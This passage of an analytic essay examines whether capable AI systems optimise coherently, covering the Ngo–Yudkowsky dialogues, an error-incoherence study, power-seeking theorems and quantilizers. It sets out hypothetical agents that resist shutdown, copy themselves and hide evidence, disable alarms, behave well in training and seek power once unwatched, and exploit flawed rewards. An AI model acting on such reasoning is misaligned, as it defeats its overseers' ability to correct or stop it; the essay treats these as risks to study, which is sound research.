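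In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023), another philosopher, Adam Bales, examined the argument that an advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility because others could otherwise exploit it. He concluded that the argument fails, but that the way it fails helps people to model such systems. The fruit trades show one weakness, since the person loses nothing unless someone offers all three exchanges, and a system has to avoid only the losses it actually encounters. Yudkowsky's side can reply that hard tasks involve many choices, sometimes against opponents who look for such weaknesses, but the pressure towards coherence then depends on how large the losses are.

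Those losses may be small. A trader who earns ten apples a day and loses one by going round the circle still gains nine. If her rivals earn eight, she is the best trader in the market despite an obvious inconsistency. Training will tend to remove the fault eventually, but she can outperform her rivals before it does.

### "Humans are broken things"

Humans are the only example so far of how incoherent a species can be and still build computers. In the first dialogue, Ngo asked how Yudkowsky's picture of a robust, general search fit with the effects of culture, given that cavemen and modern people differ greatly in their goals, reasoning styles, moral constraints and conformity. Yudkowsky answered that "humans are broken things", and that if it were possible to build computers while working even worse than humans do, he and Ngo would be having the conversation at that lower level of intelligence.

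Ngo first replied that this didn't matter much because the AIs would be just above human level and therefore only a bit less broken, but the transcript marks that message as retracted. He gave his considered view in a summary two days later. He granted that Yudkowsky might be right about the limit of increasing intelligence, but said that the most relevant systems are the earliest ones above human level. Humans deviate from pure consequentialism in all sorts of ways, so he argued that early AGIs could plausibly be superhuman and still deviate strongly, though not necessarily in the same ways as humans. Developers could influence those deviations through training.

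Yudkowsky warned against hoping that AI would share the odd features of humans, even if developers tried to train them in. He also thought these deviations already begin to shrink between a "village idiot" and Einstein. His example was von Neumann, who helped develop the theory of utility functions and, in Yudkowsky's view, reflected on his own reasoning.

A reader of the dialogue who had looked into von Neumann's life thought he was a poor example of someone making rational trade-offs. He was terrified of dying at the end of his life, yet he had taken many reckless risks with his health. He overate and steadily gained weight. He also drove aggressively and supposedly wrecked a car about once a year.

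These stories suggest that someone can be extraordinarily coherent in mathematics and much less so elsewhere. They don't prove that von Neumann was incoherent, since he may have enjoyed food and fast driving enough to accept the risks when he was younger. A commenter answered a similar objection by saying that nobody claims humans are perfect consequentialists, only that their resemblance to consequentialists makes their actions effective. This defends the laser analogy but leaves Ngo's question open, because humans achieve a great deal while resembling consequentialists rather poorly.

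In their second dialogue, Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what the messiness of real minds implies. Ngo said that messiness predictably makes high-level abstractions such as consequentialism less applicable. Yudkowsky replied that good abstractions still apply, with some messiness around them. Ngo suggested that humans pursue goals well in new environments only because they can reflect on what they are doing, or because the new environment is much like the old one. Yudkowsky denied this, saying that the brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, so that coherence can generalise widely.

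Asked whether the successes of economics were important evidence for expected utility, Yudkowsky said that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. Reaching the Moon required an enormous number of actions that worked together. A large organisation with many procedures for catching mistakes carried them out, and its people were as incoherent as anyone else. Apollo is therefore also evidence that people who aren't very coherent individually can carry out a very coherent project.

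Yudkowsky's remaining answer was that a pivotal act requires something noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering. If so, we can learn little about such a system from even an accurate account of von Neumann's faults. Evidence from AI systems is more useful because developers can test them at different sizes and on tasks of different difficulty.

### Do more capable models fail more coherently?

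Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether language models fail by consistently producing the same wrong result or by producing different results each time. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes between attempts. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are entirely inconsistent.

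Suppose a coding agent passes a particular test in 24 of 30 attempts, a pass rate *p* of 0.8. Its error is 1 − *p*, or 0.2, which is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)² = 0.04, and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.16. The error-incoherence is therefore 80 per cent. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. Over many tests, it is roughly the chance that a fresh attempt would pass a test the agent has just failed.

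The researchers mainly tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they used a logarithmic version of the split, and other versions gave similar results.

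In all the tasks and frontier models tested, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On one question about disconnection, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers almost every time.

Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much more incoherent. The same was true of attempts at the software problems. This doesn't show that extra reasoning causes incoherence, because a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

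Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Size reduced bias at a similar rate for easy and hard questions, but it reduced variance much more slowly for hard ones. Two other model families showed the same pattern, except that Llama 3's errors didn't become less consistent with size on the hardest general-knowledge questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

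In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small models, with between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional bowl. They let each model take 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell faster than variance as size increased. According to the researchers, the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. The models always chose their most likely output, so this variance came from the different starting points, unlike the variance in the other experiments.

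The paper also includes a survey of 15 people that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors, first published in 2023. Four people listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions, five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. A survey this small, based on impressions, is weak evidence, especially since people may know more about the contradictions of a famous scientist or a government than about those of an ant.

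Averaging several attempts made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. If variance makes up three-quarters of the error, averaging nine answers reduces the total error by two-thirds and variance's share of it to a quarter. The researchers note that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, where nobody can reset the situation and try again. People could still compare many plans before carrying one out, which is an advantage of a plan-only system.

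### What the study leaves open

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI doing complex tasks is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They acknowledge that they didn't investigate why incoherence grows and that their method needs tasks with a known right answer. They also believe that their tasks had no serious mismatch between what training rewards and what people want. They worry that such a mismatch would come to dominate the error, because variance and the other sources of bias shrink as models improve. This exception matters because the accident argument is about AIs whose aims differ from what people intend. The main models date from the first half of 2025, and the noisy trend with size may not continue in much more capable ones.

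They expect incoherence partly because systems that optimise one fixed objective are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems whose behaviour unfolds over time. Systems that play chess well are also a vanishingly small fraction, yet developers build them. What matters is which systems training tends to find, as with Wentworth's list of possible plans.

Error-incoherence can also mislead. An agent that fails a test once in 100 attempts is extremely reliable, but its error-incoherence on that test is 99 per cent. A high figure describes the remaining failures and doesn't mean that the system is unreliable overall. Low incoherence doesn't imply a wrong goal, because a model that has learned a false fact will also give the same wrong answer every time.

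Error-incoherence also differs from incoherence in the theorems' sense. Someone who makes the same circular fruit trades every week has inconsistent preferences, even though their behaviour doesn't vary. Behaviour can also vary when preferences are consistent, as when an agent pursues one goal perfectly but chooses at random between two equally good routes. The study therefore doesn't directly test whether competence pushes systems towards one consistent set of preferences.

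### Random failure and steady pursuit

The two accidents that Hägele and colleagues contrast, one caused by variance and the other by bias, call for different precautions. Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and occasionally opens the wrong valve for no consistent reason. Engineers can add a second system that checks each action. It will catch most of the mistakes if its errors are independent of the first system's, and the AI won't try to get around it. Now suppose the AI pursues higher output than its operators want and disables an alarm whenever it would stop production. Running the same AI again will produce the same decision, and a second copy used as a checker may approve it. If engineers protect that alarm, the AI may look for another way to keep the plant running.

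Random failures are also unlikely to combine into a long harmful plan. If a breakout takes five steps and a system takes each one by accident 1 per cent of the time, the chance of it taking all five is one in ten billion. A system that is trying to break out and succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance of completing all five. The two nanomachine accidents, the disguised design and the breakout, both need this kind of persistence. But a single random mistake can still be catastrophic if the system controls something dangerous enough, such as a machine that copies itself.

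An AI could also combine the two, by adopting a wrong aim at random and then pursuing it steadily. Suppose an agent looks after a company's servers properly in 95 of 100 runs. In the other five it tries to avoid being shut down, copies itself elsewhere and hides the evidence. If a test records only whether the agent did its job, 95 per cent of the error counts as variance, even though the agent coherently pursues a wrong aim in each bad run. Repeating the run would usually give a good result, but that doesn't help once a copy has escaped. To detect this, researchers would have to check individual runs to see whether the steps after the first bad decision keep serving the same aim.

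## Whether imperfect optimisers still seek power

Almost any aim could lead an agent to copy itself elsewhere to escape shutdown, because an agent can achieve few aims once it has been switched off. Premise 4 of the accident argument, that agent-like systems with slightly wrong aims cause severe accidents, depends heavily on this reasoning. If very different aims all give an agent a reason to seek power, by acquiring resources or options or by avoiding shutdown, people can expect conflict with it even without knowing what is wrong with its aims. But the reasoning usually assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, which no real system does.

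### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals call for the same means. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known cases for it, in 2008 and 2012. The means they and others have proposed include staying alive, keeping one's present goals, gathering information and acquiring resources. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an agent whose only goal is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and which turns the planet and everyone on it into computers to do so.

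*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) treats most of these means as forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. Survival usually adds options without removing any, because a surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a dead agent can do. Free information is similar, because the agent can always ignore it.

### Counting end states

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised the idea in theorems about optimal policies. The environment has a finite number of states, as in the theorem about world models, but here the agent's reward depends on which state it is in.

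For example, suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down for good. If it goes right, it enters a room with three exits, each leading to a different state where it will stay forever. Its reward depends only on which of the four end states it reaches, and the rewards for those states are drawn independently from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal robot goes right with probability 3/4. With 99 exits, it goes right with probability 0.99.

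The argument also works without random rewards. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best end state, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the exits makes going right best. Each set that favours shutdown can be matched in this way with its own set that favours going right, so at least as many sets favour going right as favour shutdown. "Tend" in the paper's title refers to this count of the ways to shuffle rewards between states, which doesn't predict which rewards developers will choose.

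Turner and colleagues measure the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step the agent waits. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the room with three exits has 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

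Optimal agents don't always take the more powerful option. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can go to a place that gives access to three end states or take a more direct route to two of them. The first option has a power of 3/4 and the second has 2/3, but the first is a detour if the highest reward is in an end state that the direct route also reaches. With randomly drawn rewards, the first option is optimal only a third of the time.

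The theorems apply most clearly to shutdown, because an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other end state. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they did not yet have a formal account of when seeking power disempowers others. A critic on an online forum argued that the theorems don't apply in states where the agent can reverse its move. This limit is sensible, because an agent gives up no options by making a move it can undo. Premise 4 is about harm to people, so supporting it takes much more than a proof that most goals favour staying switched on.

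### Adding mistakes

Now suppose the robot makes its first move at random 40 per cent of the time and optimally the rest of the time. It goes right with probability

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65

With 99 exits, the robot goes right with probability 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.794. If ε is the share of random first moves and *n* is the number of exits, that probability is (1 − ε) × *n*/(*n* + 1) + ε/2. In this model, the tendency to avoid shutdown weakens gradually as ε rises, but with more than one exit the probability of going right stays above one half until every first move is random.

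However, survival is very easy in this model because it takes only one move. Suppose instead that it takes ten correct moves in a row, with two options each time, and any mistake leads to shutdown. A robot that moves at random 40 per cent of the time gets each move right 80 per cent of the time, but gets all ten right only 11 per cent of the time. Even if 99 goals in 100 favour survival, this robot shuts down about nine times in ten. If it moves at random only 4 per cent of the time, it survives about 81 per cent of the time. Escaping from competent operators is much more like the ten-move case, so random mistakes protect people far better than the first calculation suggests.

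Later mistakes can also remove the reason to survive. A robot that goes right and then picks an exit at random can expect only the average reward of the three exits. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that average exceeds the reward for shutdown only half the time. A robot that foresaw its own bad choices would therefore have no general reason to keep its options open.

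Options also matter only if the agent can find them. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an agent with an astronomical number of actions. If it first goes left, it can reach two end states, each through half of its next actions. If it first goes right, it can reach three, but only one action leads to each of the first two, and all the others lead to the third. An optimal agent therefore has more options on the right. An agent that learns by trying actions at random has more usable options on the left, because it will almost certainly never find the two rare end states on the right. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, where nobody would say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win, even though some choice of ticket would.

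### What replaces optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They required only that its decision-making be retargetable, meaning that changing its goal can redirect it to a different kind of outcome. If each goal that leads an agent to shut down has *n* different rearrangements that lead it to survive, and no two shutdown goals share a rearrangement, then at least *n* times as many goals lead to survival as to shutdown.

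They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The agent can die to a ghost immediately, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to the agent, in some order. The table shows how likely different agents are to choose death.

| How the agent chooses | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
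| Takes the worst outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Picks at random, with chances that rise exponentially with value | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 1/3 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every agent except the last chooses death a third of the time on average. These agents consider only how much each outcome is worth, so across all the arrangements they choose each of the three outcomes equally often, and two of the three require survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove similar results for quantilizers that pick at random from the best fraction of all outcomes.

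The result therefore covers very poor optimisers, but this has little to do with intelligence. An agent that always picks the worst outcome survives as often as one that always picks the best. All these agents can reach whichever outcome they pick, and that can take great skill. Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. The robot at the fork goes right half the time if its first move is random, but three-quarters of the time if it picks an end state at random and goes there.

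It also matters whether the agent values outcomes or actions. At the start of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible moves. Suppose only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. If an agent cares about where it ends up, most goals favour the ladder. If it just likes some moves more than others, its favourite will be a different move four times out of five, and it will die. Turner and Tadepalli consider this second kind of agent less worrying but also less useful.

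In the same game, an early learning method called DQN never got out of the first room, so changing the rewards could not redirect it to anything outside. A later method, Go-Explore, explored far more of the game and could learn to pursue many more outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, meaning that changing the rewards can redirect them to more outcomes. They think the agents of 2022 were safe in this respect because they couldn't learn the complicated behaviour needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes, not because they lacked an incentive.

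If they are right, the fork example's lack of a safe threshold is misleading. An agent needs a certain level of skill before it can resist shutdown. But it may reach that level while still making many mistakes, and the theorems can't be used to calculate what the level is.

### Goals that come from training

These arguments all count possible goals, which can produce absurd numbers. In the discussion of plans to cure cancer, one commenter considered goals that rank every possible history of what an agent observes. The chance that a random goal of this kind favours dying is smaller than the chance of picking the same atom twice at random from the whole universe. But most such goals are gibberish, like wanting one exact sequence of pixels, and no developer tries to train an agent to have them.

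Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, counted only the goals that fit an agent's training. They assume that the agent has learned a goal under which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many goals fit, because training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent never visited. Shuffling those rewards produces other goals that fit equally well.

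The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. If it can reach *n* states that it can keep returning to, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit its training lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

The states count only if the agent is patient enough, so the duration of its goals matters here too. If the agent reaches one of these states on its third step and stays there, a discount factor of 0.9 makes staying worth 8.1 times as much as a single immediate visit, and the state counts. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth only half as much as an immediate visit, and the state doesn't count.

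Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal, which training picks at random from those that fit. They assume that rewards are never negative, so the agent never loses reward by carrying on, and that it can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. Finally, they assume that the agent pursues its learned goal optimally, even if that goal is wrong, so the proof doesn't cover a trained agent that pursues its goal imperfectly.

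Random selection is the weakest of these assumptions, and one of their own examples counts against it. In CoinRun, a simple video game, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal, but a simple and understandable one. If its goal had been picked at random from all those that fitted its training, it would have gone somewhere arbitrary. Training evidently favours some goals over others, and researchers have to find out by experiment whether it favours goals that lead an agent to resist shutdown.

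Turner came to doubt the link between rewards and goals. He had already softened an early claim in the blog post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he called one of his results "a bit tautological". His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, as Turner and Tadepalli summarise it, argues that reward adjusts a network during training but doesn't ensure that the trained agent will try to get reward in new situations. If so, a theorem about what most reward functions favour is, by itself, little guide to what trained agents will do. Turner and Tadepalli's result could still apply if changing the rewards changes the goals the agent ends up with, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities, but they call this speculation.

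Developers can also train against power-seeking directly. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith writes that evolution often rewarded power-seeking in humans, whereas AI developers would be trying to prevent it and might not find that very hard. He still thinks that systems that plan strategically in pursuit of bad objectives will by default have incentives to seek power.

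In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo describes a way for such training to fail. An agent with a wrong, far-reaching goal behaves well in training because it predicts that its supervisors would penalise anything else. This earns it high rewards, which reinforce the goal that made it behave well. When it detects that training is over, it seeks power more directly. The argument doesn't rely on random goals, but it does require an agent skilled enough to predict its supervisors' reactions and notice when they stop watching. A less capable agent would give itself away during training, when its supervisors could still correct it.

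### When power is worth its price

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve a goal from the claim that the agent will seek power. The first can be true without the second, because agents have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest for one. More money would help a teacher with nearly everything she wants to do, but she doesn't rob a bank to get it. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that an AI would be willing to disempower humanity to achieve its goals.

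This objection applies even to an optimal AI, because an agent can be optimal for a mixture of goals that includes leaving people in charge. But premise 4 assumes that the mixture is slightly wrong, and the objection leaves open whether the goal of leaving people in charge would be strong enough despite that error.

Other philosophers question how much the theorems establish. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. According to Tarsney, Thorstad concludes that they don't strongly support worries about catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that for agents with randomly selected desires, rational choice favours options that leave less to chance and options that preserve those desires. But according to Tarsney, Gallow doesn't count power-seeking among the genuinely convergent goals. Gallow also warns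 that defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost makes it trivially true that power is useful. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality doesn't even require agents to preserve their goals.

Tarsney defends part of the idea. He proves that an agent that maximises expected utility, and whose goals are unknown, is more likely than not to prefer one position to another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then it may be impossible to say which position is more powerful.

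Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest would prefer the first position, because it would be certain to get an acceptable outcome, compared with a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome would prefer the second, because its chance of getting that outcome would be 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting which position an agent will prefer therefore requires some knowledge of its goals.

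The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent can get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal has reason to seek such power, unless it is already doing very well by that goal or would lose a great deal by trying. If AI agents face many rivals, and seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of rather little use in predicting their behaviour.

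Whether an agent gains by trying to take control depends partly on its abilities. Suppose it can achieve 50 per cent of what it wants by doing its job, 95 per cent by taking control, and nothing if it tries to take control and fails. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.5/0.95, or about 53 per cent. If doing its job would achieve 90 per cent, the chance must be above about 95 per cent. An agent far from optimal at outwitting people will seldom have chances this good, so it has good reason to keep doing its job.

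Limited ability makes power-seeking less attractive to an agent that knows its limits, but an agent that overestimates its ability may seek power more often. For example, it may try to gain power because it believes its chance of success is 60 per cent when it is actually 5 per cent. Most such attempts will fail, and people can learn from them if the damage is small. But an agent that controls dangerous equipment could do severe harm during a failed attempt.

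### How much harm a weak tendency can do

An agent can tend to avoid shutdown without making near-perfect choices, so premise 4 can hold even for quite imperfect agents. But the agent must care about outcomes, know how to reach many that depend on its survival, and be patient enough to want them. Its training must also not have made it prefer shutdown when people ask for it. Useful systems can lack some of these features. A theorem prover that knows only the rules of proof lacks the knowledge to keep itself switched on, however strong its search, and an assistant whose goals end with each task has little reason to avoid shutdown.

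Tarsney says that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. For weaker systems, the chance that an attempt succeeds matters as much as the chance that the agent makes one. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 per cent chance of trying to escape human control, so about ten will try. If each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.1 per cent. If each attempt has one chance in ten, it is about 65 per cent.

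This calculation assumes that the agents act independently. Copies of one model may all make the same choice in the same situation. A 1 per cent tendency could then mean a 99 per cent chance that none tries to gain power and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 do, perhaps helping one another. People would be less likely to get a warning from an early failure, and if the copies did try, the guards would face a thousand attempts at once.

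## Systems built to optimise less

Developers could try building an AI to choose less well than it could, so that it is less likely to seek power and less likely to gain it if it tries. This would weaken the accident argument only if the AI could still solve the hardest problems, since it is easy to make a safe AI that achieves nothing. The best-developed proposal limits how strongly a system selects among actions that people would ordinarily take.

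### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, set out this proposal, the quantilizer, in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If the most profitable plan would crash the market, an optimiser will choose it. A quantilizer picks at random from a larger set of profitable plans, many of which a human trader might have followed.

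It works in four steps:

1. Start with a base distribution, such as the actions a human might take, each weighted by how likely the human is to take it.
2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates the human. As *q* approaches zero, it comes to choose the best action the human has any chance of taking.

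The safety guarantee has a short proof. Let *B*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The kept actions make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution, so the quantilizer multiplies their probabilities by 1/*q* and never takes any other action. Therefore *Q*(*a*) is at most *B*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

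Σ *Q*(*a*)*h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *B*(*a*)*h*(*a*)

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 per cent therefore has an expected harm at most ten times that of the base distribution. The proof needs no assumptions about the score, so the guarantee holds even if developers have written the score badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can vouch for any particular apple.

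### How rare success is compared with catastrophe

Suppose a fraction *p* of the base actions solve a task and a fraction *r* cause a catastrophe. If the score ranks every solution above every failure, a quantilizer needs *q* = 2*p* to have an even chance of success, because solutions then make up half of the actions it picks from. Its chance of causing a catastrophe is at most

*r*/*q* = *r*/(2*p*)

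If one base action in 10,000 solves the task and one in a million causes a catastrophe, this bound is 0.5 per cent. For a harder task that only one action in a billion solves, the same *r* gives a bound of 500, which guarantees nothing because no probability can exceed 1.

The bound for the harder task would be 0.5 per cent again if only one base action in 100 billion caused a catastrophe. The bound depends on how rare catastrophes are compared with solutions. To have an even chance of success and keep the bound at or below 1 per cent, catastrophes must be at least 50 times rarer than solutions. Premise 5 of the accident argument, that risk rises with difficulty, therefore holds for this bound if harder tasks make solutions rarer without making catastrophes rarer by at least the same factor.

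Estimating *r* would be hard. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below one in a million, researchers would need about 3 million independent trials without a catastrophe. They could try to improve the ratio by choosing a better base distribution, for example by imitating expert chemists instead of ordinary people. This should make solutions to chemistry problems more common, but experts may also be more likely to make something dangerous.

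The base distribution can also make a quantilizer unsafe, because the quantilizer draws its actions from it. Suppose the distribution consists of computer programs, with short programs more likely than long ones. A short program that builds a powerful optimiser may then be far more likely than a long program that does the task carefully.

### Why the bound is a worst case

The actual risk reaches *r*/(2*p*) only if every catastrophic action ranks high enough for the quantilizer to keep it. If catastrophes are equally common among high-scoring and low-scoring actions, the quantilizer causes one with probability *r*, or one in a million, on both the easier and the harder task. Wentworth claims that most workable plans for curing cancer acquire resources in hostile ways. If that is true of the plans in the base distribution, the risk would be close to the worst case, but it may not be true of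 plans that medical researchers would write.

When people don't know which actions are harmful, no other method gives a better guarantee than quantilization. Carey (2019) sets out the proof in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* If an agent takes one action 1,000 times as often as the base distribution does, and all the hidden harm is in that action, the agent does 1,000 times as much harm. Limiting the worst case therefore means limiting this factor for every action. An agent scores highest within that limit by taking the top-ranked actions as often as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does. *Explained simply quantilizers* treats this result as the important part of Taylor's work, because the general idea of keeping an AI close to a safe policy is now common.

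The guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much *better* an action can be than its score indicates. Without that limit, a quantilizer can do harm by leaving out something useful that nobody thought to reward. For example, the operators of a plant might stop work one day in a hundred to report a gas leak. If the score counts only the plant's output, those days rank low, and a quantilizer that imitates the operators' highest-scoring days never reports a leak.

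Carey examined what happens without that limit. If hidden benefits are unlimited but hidden losses are limited, either full optimisation or plain imitation gives the best guarantee. For example, if the best action scores 10 and hidden losses can't exceed 3, optimising guarantees 7. Imitating people whose average score is 5 and whose average hidden loss is at most 1 guarantees only 4. But if hidden losses could reach 100, imitation would give the better guarantee. If both benefits and losses are unlimited, only imitation guarantees anything.

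*When to use quantilization* considers this last case the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because the task's effects could spread very widely. Imitating people would still be safe in theory, but it would basically produce an AI that thinks like a human, only faster. The essay leaves open whether a quantilizer could do any realistic pivotal task.

Long tasks create another difficulty, because a quantilizer that chooses one step at a time can make a harmful action more likely at every step. Suppose a breakout takes ten steps, and the base distribution gives each one a probability of 1/100, independently of the others. The probability of all ten is then 10⁻²⁰. A quantilizer that chooses each step from the top 10 per cent may take each with probability 1/10, which raises the probability of a breakout to 10⁻¹⁰. If it chooses from the top 1 per cent, it may break out every time.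 MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Developers could have the quantilizer choose among whole plans instead, but then the base distribution has to contain complete successful plans, which may be extremely rare for a long project.

### Trying quantilizers out

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a score that differed from the real aim. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, but it scored points for being further to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, but it scored points for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, players can trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely, and Carey assumed that the designer wanted a high score without this trick.

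The optimisers, which were trained to maximise the score, exploited the flaw in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers, which learned from recordings of people playing, achieved the real aim better than the optimisers in every game.

However, they beat plain imitation in only one of the three games, Hopper, where a quantilizer that imitated the top 1 per cent of recordings did much better than an AI that imitated all of them. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in Video Pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since the top 1 per cent of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four recordings.

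*Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-*n* sampling as a simpler method that is almost as good. It obeys a similar bound, because choosing the best of *n* samples makes an action at most *n* times as likely. The method needs about 0.69/*p* samples to have an even chance of including a solution. For the easier task above, that is about 6,900 samples, and the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.7 per cent. The harder task needs about 690 million samples, which is too many for people to judge.

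Developers would therefore want to train a system that behaves like a quantilizer without generating all those samples. How to do this is an open problem, according to a reply to a reader in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, is sceptical of limiting optimisation at all. It accepts the intuition that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimisation than doing the task properly, but predicts that such limits would hurt performance too much to be worth it, because they restrict an AI's planning everywhere, including where strong planning is harmless. A quantilizer does restrict everything equally, because it is designed on the assumption that harm could be anywhere.

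### Why "good enough" can still be extreme

A satisficer accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set threshold. If it needs 100 paperclips, it can buy a box of them or turn a city into a paperclip factory. Both actions meet the threshold, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer buying the box.

The rule can even favour extreme actions if the threshold is a probability of success. If the AI must be 99.9999 per cent certain of having 100 paperclips, an ordinary order might not be enough, because shops sometimes send the wrong item, but buying up every shop and guarding the stock might be. People who could switch the AI off are another source of uncertainty, so even a modest goal can bring it into conflict with them.

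A satisficer might also build an optimiser and leave the work to it, because optimising is a very effective way to reach a threshold. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer draws its actions from a base distribution, and MIRI suggests that it could avoid this problem if handing the task to an optimiser is rare under that distribution.

On the hardest tasks, the threshold does little to reduce the need for strong search. If only one plan in a billion is good enough, the satisficer still has to find one of those plans, and it avoids only the extra work of finding the best one.

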